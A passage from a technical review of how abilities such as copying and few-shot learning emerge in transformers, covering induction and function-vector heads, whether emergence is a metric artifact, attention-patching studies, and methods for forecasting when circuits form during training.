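Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, disabling one kind of head while keeping the top heads of the other kind. When they disabled enough induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Disabling FV heads still reduced few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did in all three models. How much few-shot learning relies on each kind of head therefore varies between transformers, and a model with many copied induction heads can make more use of them.

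They also recorded both measures of in-context learning throughout training. In all three models, the reduction in loss from about the 50th token to about the 500th shrank because predictions improved more near the start of a text. Few-shot performance rose over the same period. This is further evidence against using the token-loss difference to track few-shot learning, and it comes from models trained on ordinary next-token prediction without excluding any tokens.

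The study is less informative about the phase change itself. Its checkpoints were too far apart to show when induction heads first formed, and making a model larger changes much more than the number of induction heads. The study also used only one training run for each language model.

### What still depends on the phase change

Copying depends closely on the induction phase change, as do few-shot tasks with the answer in the prompt and part of the accuracy on tasks with only a few possible labels. Keeping the answer out of the examples changed accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points over the course of training in the normal model of Şahin and colleagues, but by 0.8 in the HAPAX model. Some of the early improvement in the Pythia models could therefore have been label copying, which may help explain why their few-shot accuracy began to improve before FV scores rose.

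Abstractive few-shot learning can develop without the abrupt formation of many strong induction heads, at least in models of one to three billion parameters and on fairly simple tasks. Ordinary models may still come to rely on induction heads for such tasks, even if they could have learned the tasks without them. This would reconcile the HAPAX result with ablations in which removing induction heads hurts performance.

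FV heads do not need the phase change either, since they formed under HAPAX. An individual FV head might still have to pass through some weaker form of induction, because HAPAX left some prefix matching in place. Some FV heads in Pythia never had high induction scores, which is evidence against a strict requirement. A better test would be to trace each FV head back through the checkpoints of a HAPAX run, which has almost no strong induction heads for them to develop from.

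## Whether other abrupt capabilities come from circuits forming

The abrupt improvement during the induction phase change seems to be mainly in copying. Induction heads can serve as a model for other capabilities only if those also appear abruptly and do so because a circuit forms. Some researchers doubt that most of the reported jumps in capability are real.

### Jumps that come from the metric

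Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which models score near chance until they reach a certain size, and well above chance beyond that size. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps appear because of the metric that researchers choose. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^n$, while the average number of wrong tokens is $n(1-p)$. For a ten-token answer:

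| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, exact-match accuracy rises from about 11% to 60%. The slope of $p^{10}$ is $10p^9$, so raising per-token accuracy $p$ by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points of exact match when $p$ is 0.5 and about 6 points when it is 0.95. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with 50% per-token accuracy gets about one answer in a thousand fully right and would probably score zero on 100 questions.

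Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens in an answer would have to change, and the curves became much smoother. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that this metric rewards answers that look right. If the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 is only a small error by edit distance, but it is off by 7,000. They also complain that some of the smoother curves use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

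The arithmetic is sound, and it is a good reason to be suspicious of a jump in exact match. But it doesn't explain why per-token accuracy rises, and circuits could be the reason. It also can't explain away the induction phase change, which appears in the loss, a continuous measure. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the tasks with sharp jumps in a large benchmark collection remained emergent.

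A smooth metric can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of their tasks and found that loss on the correct answers improved even in small models with near-chance accuracy. But suppose a model gives each of the four letters in a multiple-choice question a probability of 1%, and later gives each of them 25%. The loss on the correct letter falls from 4.6 nats to 1.4 because the model has learned to answer with one of the letters, but it is still guessing which one is right.

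### Thresholds and clusters under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against overall training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

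For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the sum of squared errors in the probabilities of the four options. Giving every option 25% yields a Brier score of

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The Brier score improved before the threshold too, but it did not get better than 0.75 until the loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold therefore does not result from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

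Scores climbed gradually once the loss passed the threshold, so the curves bend rather than jump. That isn't much like the induction phase change, which is over within a few billion tokens. But the checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, so a circuit could have formed between two of them unnoticed. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so it does not carry over to other models.

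Zhao and colleagues, whose runs succeeded or failed depending on the seed, checked whether this split was an effect of the metric. For the addition task, they replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The runs still formed two clusters. Their retrained language models also formed two clusters when measured by loss on MMLU questions, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). In some conditions, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of the same models' overall training loss had a single smooth peak.

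Their results also distinguish the size at which some runs succeed from the size at which most do. No network with one or two layers succeeded at adding numbers longer than those in training. At three layers some runs suddenly did, which suggests that the task requires a minimum capacity. Above that size, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and the most common result jumped only when successes came to outnumber failures. If the success rate rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five sizes, a typical single run switches from failing to succeeding somewhere in the middle. An observer with one model per size would place the threshold there, although smaller models can already learn the task.

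So at least some jumps are real in the sense that a given model either has the ability or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues did not examine what differed inside the successful networks.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation for how training loss can fall smoothly if models acquire abilities suddenly. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that a model learns many discrete skills, or quanta, each of them abruptly, and that the sum of these jumps looks smooth.

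A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the $k$-th most useful skill lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $1/k^2$, and the model learns the skills in order of usefulness. After $n$ skills, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

This is a smooth power law, like the scaling laws that researchers measure. The thousandth skill removes only about 0.1% of the remaining loss, even if the model goes from never using it to always using it. In this picture, copying helps with such a large share of tokens that induction heads form early and produce a visible bump in the loss curve.

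Michaud and colleagues identified continuing a numbered list as one such skill in Pythia models. A smooth loss curve is compatible with the hypothesis but weak evidence for it, since abilities that improve gradually would also produce one. Following particular skills through training gives better evidence.

### Patching later attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues did this with the public Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and tested four abilities:

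- **Copying:** repeat a string and get its last token right.
- **In-context repetition:** complete "atten" with "tion" after an earlier "attention".
- **Pattern completion:** continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** finish the sentence about John giving Mary a drink.

Each test was a single prompt. The researchers took each ability to appear at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most probable one. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, but runs of the same size varied widely. Some small models never learned the copying task, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump does not depend on counting only the top answer.

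They then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint and, one head at a time, replaced the head's attention pattern with the one the later checkpoint produced on the same prompt. Everything else, including the head's value and output matrices, came from the earlier checkpoint. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, after excluding heads that had merely begun to attend more to the first token. Patching the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer recovered less.

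In the copying task, two of the important heads had at first spread their attention roughly evenly. One came to attend to the previous token, and the other to the token to copy. In the John-and-Mary sentence, one head that had attended mostly to "John" switched to "Mary".

This is more than a coincidence in timing, because the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the task and mainly lacked the right attention. But the new attention pattern came from a model that could solve the task, so it may contain most of the solution. If a head already copies whatever it attends to, pointing it at the correct token nearly gives it the answer. The experiment shows what the earlier model lacked, but not why the model took so long to learn it. The clamping experiments on induction heads showed that one part of a circuit can improve suddenly just because another part has become useful.

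The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. A stricter test is whether the same heads matter for other prompts. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, 23% of the heads that mattered for either of two copying prompts mattered for both, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. In one run the figures were 7% and 5%. The model also learned to solve different prompts at different times. It therefore seems to acquire a mechanism that is partly shared across prompts, along with something that determines when it is used, rather than one circuit that switches on a skill.

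These checkpoints are also 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so even a change that took most of that interval would look abrupt.

The variation between seeds seems to conflict with earlier evidence that induction heads form at nearly the same time in every run. The choice of test may explain the difference. In-context repetition, the closest of the four tasks to plain induction, appeared early even in small models. Copying a long string exactly requires more than an induction head, and results on a single prompt are sensitive to chance differences between runs.

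### Sparse patterns and long contexts

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, a one-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and then produces 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the choice of inputs stays fixed throughout training. The loss fell in steps, and at each step the model learned which inputs determine one output bit. During one step that the researchers examined closely, the attention of two heads narrowed onto the right inputs at the same moment.

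When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct inputs, the steps disappeared and the model learned almost at once. The hard part was evidently finding the inputs, not computing their parity.

They then varied the number of bits that each output depended on. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any version of the task. With 16, it did worst when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. The difficulty rises with the number of ways to choose the bits. With 16 inputs, there are 16 ways to choose one bit, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all of them.

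The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step. Each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, according to one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from the sequence. The attention pattern is simple and never changes, but wider rows make the relevant cells harder to find. The plateau grew longer as the researchers widened the rows from 4 to 256 cells, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 training steps at any width. Changing the number of rules mostly didn't affect the plateau.

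More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one soon. This could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier. Adding layers made the parity task harder, though, so the benefit does not come from size in general. The artificial tasks also need attention to fixed positions, whereas an induction head must find its target by content, and the researchers acknowledge that content-based patterns may behave differently.

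### From a jump in training to a jump with size

If larger models acquire an ability sooner, a jump during training can also appear as a jump with model size. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, gives figures for a few-shot task in which Pythia models must pick up labels from the examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | Step at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 70 million | Not within 143,000 steps |
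| 160 million | About 12,400 |
| 410 million | 3,933 |
| 1 billion | 3,822 |

At step 5,000, the ability is absent in the model with 160 million parameters and present in the one with 410 million. At the end of training, the apparent threshold lies between 70 and 160 million. Both comparisons meet Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, even though most of the models differ only in when they acquire the ability. Baherwani and colleagues explain the clusters of successful and failed runs in the same way. When an ability appears at a random time, some runs end before it does, and larger models have fewer such runs because they tend to acquire the ability earlier.

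This partly connects emergence during training with emergence as models get larger. The circuit explanation is still a guess for the famous cases, such as three-digit addition in GPT-3, because nobody has traced the relevant circuit through the training of those models.

### Removing one part of a circuit

A circuit whose parts are useless alone should fail almost completely when it loses one of them. Dong tested this on seven abilities in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The abilities included the John-and-Mary task, subject–verb agreement, counting, copying and judging which of two numbers is greater. At each checkpoint, Dong disabled attention heads one at a time and counted a head as part of the circuit if the ability required it.

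If each of $K$ parts contributed equally, removing one would leave $1 - 1/K$ of the ability, which is 50% with two parts and 83% with six. The median remaining after removing one part was 16.7%, and all 32 cases were below the equal-contribution prediction. Removing a random head that was not one of the parts left the ability at 100%.

Dong selected the parts because removing them destroyed the ability, so a large loss was almost certain. The assumption of equal contributions is also a weak baseline. The control shows that the damage was specific to certain heads, but the 17% figure can't be taken as a measurement of circuits in general.

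Only 32 of 120 combinations of model, checkpoint and ability qualified, because the ability had to be present and to have at least two individually necessary heads. The excluded cases may be as informative. By the end of training, the models with 410 million and one billion parameters had no individually necessary head for copying, and disabling any single head left accuracy unchanged at 95%. Dong attributes this to the models having built interchangeable copies of the parts by then. Researchers therefore have to look for a circuit soon after an ability appears, rather than in a large model that has finished training.

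Dong ran a cleaner test on small artificial networks, training them to report the parity of $K$ bits, a task in which knowing all but one of the bits is no better than knowing none. Some networks had already learned to use a few of the bits. With three bits still to learn, the median wait was 4,550 steps when the total was three, 6,225 when it was four and 5,412 when it was five. The wait depended mostly on the number of missing parts and hardly on the size of the finished circuit. If real circuits behave this way, a large and complicated ability could appear soon after its last missing part becomes learnable. But the parts of a language model's circuits are often useful on their own, unlike the individual bits in the parity task.

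Another of Dong's experiments went wrong in an instructive way. The networks were supposed to learn to add the last $K$ tokens (with the total wrapping round at 64). When two neighbouring positions $t-1$ and $t$ both follow this rule, however, subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1}$$

so a network can find the answer from only two earlier tokens, whatever $K$ is. For $K$ of three or more, the networks learned this shortcut. Accuracy still rose as if they had learned the intended sum. Dong discovered the problem by testing positions where the two methods give different answers, and withdrew the affected estimates. A sudden rise in accuracy shows that a network has learned something, and it takes a separate test to find out what.

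### Grammar, and abilities that need examples

Syntax is an example that involves neither copying nor a model that reads from left to right. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied BERT, a masked language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Chen's team observed abrupt learning when specific attention heads learned syntactic structure.

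Zhao and colleagues also studied grammar in small transformers that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a cruder one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, having learned neither rule consistently. The larger networks that failed had therefore often learned the word-order rule, much as a network can memorise answers instead of learning from context.

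*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2023) argues roughly that many emergent abilities are really one ability, in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks, a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential for the other abilities, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, does not produce genuine reasoning.

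Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds, because later models do very well on mathematics, programming and science questions. Today's models solve hard problems without worked examples. This shows that reasoning does not generally require few-shot prompting, though it does not refute the finding about the older models.

An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), described by Berti and colleagues, gives the idea some support. The researchers continued training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but on multiple-choice questions the mixed version jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar jump. The Basque-only version had lost nearly all its ability to infer simple rules from examples, such as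 picking the largest number in a list, within the first 2,000 steps, whereas the mixed version kept over 94% of it. When the researchers limited how far the weights could move, the model trained without English also improved on the questions. Losing in-context learning seems to have blocked the other gains, though large changes to the weights may have damaged several abilities at once. The result is also a counterexample to the view that models with the same loss have the same abilities.

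Even if Lu and colleagues were right that these abilities are all in-context learning, induction heads would not explain the abrupt gains in larger models, since they also form in models far too small for these tasks. FV heads are better candidates, but their scores show no clear trend with model size either. Explaining the gains would therefore still require understanding the mechanisms behind in-context learning, which researchers have only partly identified.

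The symbolic heads that continue ABA and ABB patterns come closest to a circuit for a broader skill. According to Berti and colleagues, the same three stages appear in three kinds of reasoning task, including verbal analogies, and in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lack robust heads for the first stage and do poorly on the pattern task. This suggests that the circuit appears with scale, but GPT-2 is also older and learned from different data. Comparing finished models also cannot show whether the circuit and the ability appeared together.

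### What a circuit explanation of a broad skill would need

The abilities that researchers have traced through training are narrow. Most of the evidence from language models concerns copying, lists, names and agreement, in models with at most about a billion parameters. Berti and colleagues propose three tests for a mechanistic explanation: a simple circuit should track the ability, changing the circuit should change the behaviour, and the description of the circuit should be enough to predict the behaviour without the details of the weights. Researchers have not applied these tests to most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. Patching attention meets the second test for a few prompts. The third is much harder to meet, and even the simple description of an induction head accounts for only about three quarters of its usefulness in a tiny model.

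Some sharp changes may not need a new circuit. Berti and colleagues discuss work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them, and its validation loss also changed sharply. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers its loss most, and that the biographies become worth storing only once they make up enough of the data. The same circuit for recalling facts could operate on both sides of the threshold.

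Averaging scores across questions can also create a bend. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The opposite trends cancelled out for a while, so the average stayed flat until both turned upwards.

MMLU could provide a convincing test of whether a circuit forming can explain an abrupt gain in a broad capability. One circuit is unlikely to contain law, medicine and history, but answering any of the questions also requires the model to match the right option to its letter. If knowledge accumulated gradually but this matching ability formed abruptly, scores could jump across all subjects. Researchers could check by asking the same questions without letters and comparing the probabilities of the full answers. If the bend at a loss of 2.2 disappeared,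 they could look for the heads that link options to letters and patch their attention into a checkpoint from before the bend. The explanation would be more convincing if patching the same heads raised the score across subjects and seeds, patching random heads did not, and preventing those heads from forming during training kept the score at chance.

A jump in performance on mathematics problems would be harder to attribute to a circuit forming. A solution takes many steps, and every step must be correct, just as exact match requires every token to be correct. If a model needs ten steps and performs each correctly 80% of the time, it solves 11% of the problems. Modest improvements in several ordinary circuits could raise the accuracy of each step to 95%, and the model would then solve 60% of the problems without any single circuit having formed at the jump.

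## Forecasting and steering when a circuit forms

A developer might want three forecasts. The first uses only the settings of the run to predict, before training starts, when a known circuit will form. The second predicts the same thing during training, and might be more precise because it can use measurements from inside the network. The third and hardest is which ability will appear next when nobody has said what to look for. Researchers have made progress on forecasting known circuits, mostly induction heads.

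### Timing from the training settings

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of weight updates before induction heads start to form is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, the number of texts in each update, and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. Model size is missing because it made no measurable difference. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the text length cuts it by about 35%. But each update then covers twice as much text, so the number of tokens rises by about 55% and 30% respectively.

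The Pythia models used batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0 \times 113} \approx 390$$

updates, or about 0.8 billion tokens. The real jump came later. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured a prefix-matching score of only 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens (step 512) and 0.93 at the next public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion (step 1,000).

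Part of the gap could come from different definitions of onset. Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching curve and take the first bend as the start of the rise. Howe dates onset to when the model has an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random tokens, by which time the circuit clearly works. The formula should therefore give the earlier date. But the score was still flat at step 512, more than 100 updates after the predicted start of the rise, so the formula seems to be early by about a quarter or more even under Aoyama and colleagues' definition. Pythia is also not an independent test, because six of the 35 models are Pythia models.

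The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed timing overstates the formula's precision. Both timings are measured in tokens, which are updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, so they share a factor that varies several thousandfold between models. A fairer test fits the formula to 28 models and predicts the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. That is good for a formula that uses only two settings, but individual predictions can be far off. For example, with batches of 16 texts of 2,048 tokens, induction heads began to form after about 2,900 updates on average, while the formula gives 1,800.

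The formula may be least reliable for the largest training runs. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch from 128 to 512 texts, the number of updates before induction heads formed fell by only about 16%, whereas the formula implies 40%. They also suspect that very long texts eventually delay induction heads, because the right earlier token becomes harder to find. The formula has no term for the learning rate, which was the same for all the models they trained themselves. It also leaves out model size, but we can't assume that size is irrelevant to other abilities, since Dong found that few-shot label learning appears at very different times in Pythia models of different sizes.

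### How much repetition the data must contain

A formula for timing assumes that the circuit will form. Aoyama and colleagues use two quantities to describe the data the circuit needs. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same text. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 40%. Only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 50%.

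The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text that imitated English word-pair statistics, each with a different combination of the two. They then fitted a curve for the reliability $r$ at which the best head would reach a prefix-matching score of one half, given the frequency $f$:

$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

If half of the tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 20% is enough for induction heads to form. The required reliability rises to about 37% if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, and to about 89% if only one in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than frequency. At a reliability of 10%, induction heads never formed, however common the repeats were.

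In artificial languages where each token was independent of the one before, repetition alone did not produce a head with a high prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 90%. Other measures did show some partial induction. Word categories and skewed word frequencies mattered only near the boundary.

Increasing the share of natural-text passages with repeated word pairs made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no clear effect on when the rise began. Chen, Luo and Pan had made induction heads form sooner by duplicating influential texts, many of which were repetitive. The two results may be compatible, because a score that rises more steeply reaches any given level sooner, even if the rise starts at the same time.

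### Watching for the first half of the circuit

The formula gives the same onset time for every seed. To forecast individual runs, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

Howe's alarm goes off when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token reaches a score of 0.10. It went off a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the time induction took to appear. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

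The training loss gave the same rank correlation when Howe chose the best threshold with hindsight. But it crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before induction appeared, and in at least one run it crossed afterward, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. A high correlation is therefore little evidence of a useful forecast unless the researcher also reports how early the forecast came.

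Howe used 15 of the runs to derive an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and induction appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs. For two further tests, Howe fixed the rule before the new runs existed. The rule was right for all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and for 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language.

These tests are unusually careful, but the problem was fairly easy. The slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, so always guessing the middle of the range would never have been off by more than about 15%. The alarm reduces the typical error to a few per cent, but only after most of the wait is over.

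Previous-token heads also come first in public models. In Pythia, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at the checkpoint where induction was still absent. In OLMo-2, it was 0.22 after 1 billion tokens, when there was no sign of copying. Copying was present at the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens. These checkpoints confirm the order but are too far apart to measure how much warning the previous-token score gives.

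### False alarms and how Howe fixed them

Previous-token heads have other uses, so one can form without induction following. In Howe's first language, they had hardly any use besides induction, because outside the repeated passages the next token depended only on the current one. When Howe removed the repetition in ten runs, neither induction nor previous-token heads formed, and the alarm did not go off.

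Howe then designed a language to defeat the alarm. In this language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, which made previous-token heads useful for ordinary prediction. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the alarm went off every time.

Real text is closer to this second language, since previous-token heads formed even under HAPAX, which did not reward copying. An alarm based only on these heads would probably be unreliable in a real language model.

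The repair also requires the model to have begun predicting repeated tokens slightly better at the same evaluation. Neither sign is reliable alone, because the early improvement in copying also gave transient false alarms in two of the ten runs where induction later developed. Together, the two signs produced no false alarms in ten blocked runs of either language. In the harder language, the combined alarm also ranked ten runs in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Ten runs without a false alarm are still few, since a true false-alarm rate of about one in four could produce that result by chance.

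The fixed delay of about 975 steps turned out to be a coincidence of the settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to induction, with a median of 0.843. This gives a proportional rule:

$$t_{\text{induction}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

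Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, then tested it at a new learning rate, and all five runs fell inside it. For an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from step 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as the original. Nobody yet knows why the fraction is about 0.84, or whether another circuit would have the same fraction.

An ability may not last, even if we correctly forecast when it will appear. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe saw the best prefix-matching score fall from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

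### Signals that need no known circuit

Howe's method works because researchers had already reverse-engineered the induction circuit. Other signals require no knowledge of the circuit. The local learning coefficient, for example, measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region's width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter around zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss much.

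Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about three million parameters. Wherever the curve briefly levelled off, they marked the end of a stage. They then looked for what had changed in each one:

| Training steps | Main change |
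|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common three- and four-token phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The match with the induction circuit is striking because the coefficient contains no information about attention heads. The second stage is the most interesting for forecasting, because the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to write to and read from shared directions in the residual stream before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of induction. That could give an earlier warning than previous-token attention. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit. They also could locate a plateau only after seeing the curve on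 both sides of it. So far, the method divides training into stages after the fact and can show that something changed between them, but researchers still have to find out what changed.

Most other warning signals come from work on grokking, the delayed generalisation of small networks. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's activations spread over the available directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation along the $k$-th of $d$ principal directions, the measure is

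$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log d}$$

The measure equals 1 when the variation is spread evenly across directions and 0 when it all lies along one. In all ten runs on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock), it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Interfering with the activations to prevent the fall delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, so the fall seems to be more than a by-product.

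However, this fall does not reliably predict generalisation, since MLP-only networks showed it without ever generalising. The threshold also differed on another task, so a user would first have to measure it on runs that had already succeeded.

A measure of how much the order of training updates matters gives longer warnings. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports results for networks that learned to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. Of 12 runs that generalised, 11 showed a detectable spike in the measure beforehand. At the highest learning rate, the warning covered about half of the time to generalisation, and at the lowest about 97%. A fitted formula relates the length of the warning to the time of generalisation:

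$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$$

This can't serve as a forecast, because it requires the date being forecast. It also fails for slow runs. For a network that generalises after 115,000 steps, it places the spike about 140,000 steps earlier, which is before training began.

Signals used to forecast a circuit can also appear when the network never generalises. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) took the standard grokking task of adding two numbers modulo 97 and changed only the split between training and test examples, always keeping $a+b$ and $b+a$ on the same side. The training set was still half of all examples, but it covered only about half of the distinct pairs, ignoring order, compared with about three quarters in a random split. The networks failed to generalise in all ten runs. Yet the loss still showed the spikes that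 often accompany grokking, and a measure of the circuit that normally solves the task suggested slight progress.

Howe had a similar failure with a spectral signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning on grokking tasks. In a fresh test, the signal also appeared in runs that could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training. A signal that comes before every success may also appear in every failure, and researchers can check this only by training networks that are bound to fail.

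### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

Researchers can also forecast when an ability will appear as models improve, without looking inside them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples may manage it after fine-tuning, which means further training on that task. Fine-tuning lowers the level of general capability a model needs before it can do the task, and more fine-tuning data lowers it further. By measuring how this threshold changes as they reduce the data, researchers can estimate where it would be with only the few examples in a prompt.

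They describe accuracy on a task with a line that is flat until a model's pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and then rises:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + b$$

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

The researchers fitted all the constants together, using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that had not yet acquired the abilities. They then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

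They also removed the best checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Subject | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

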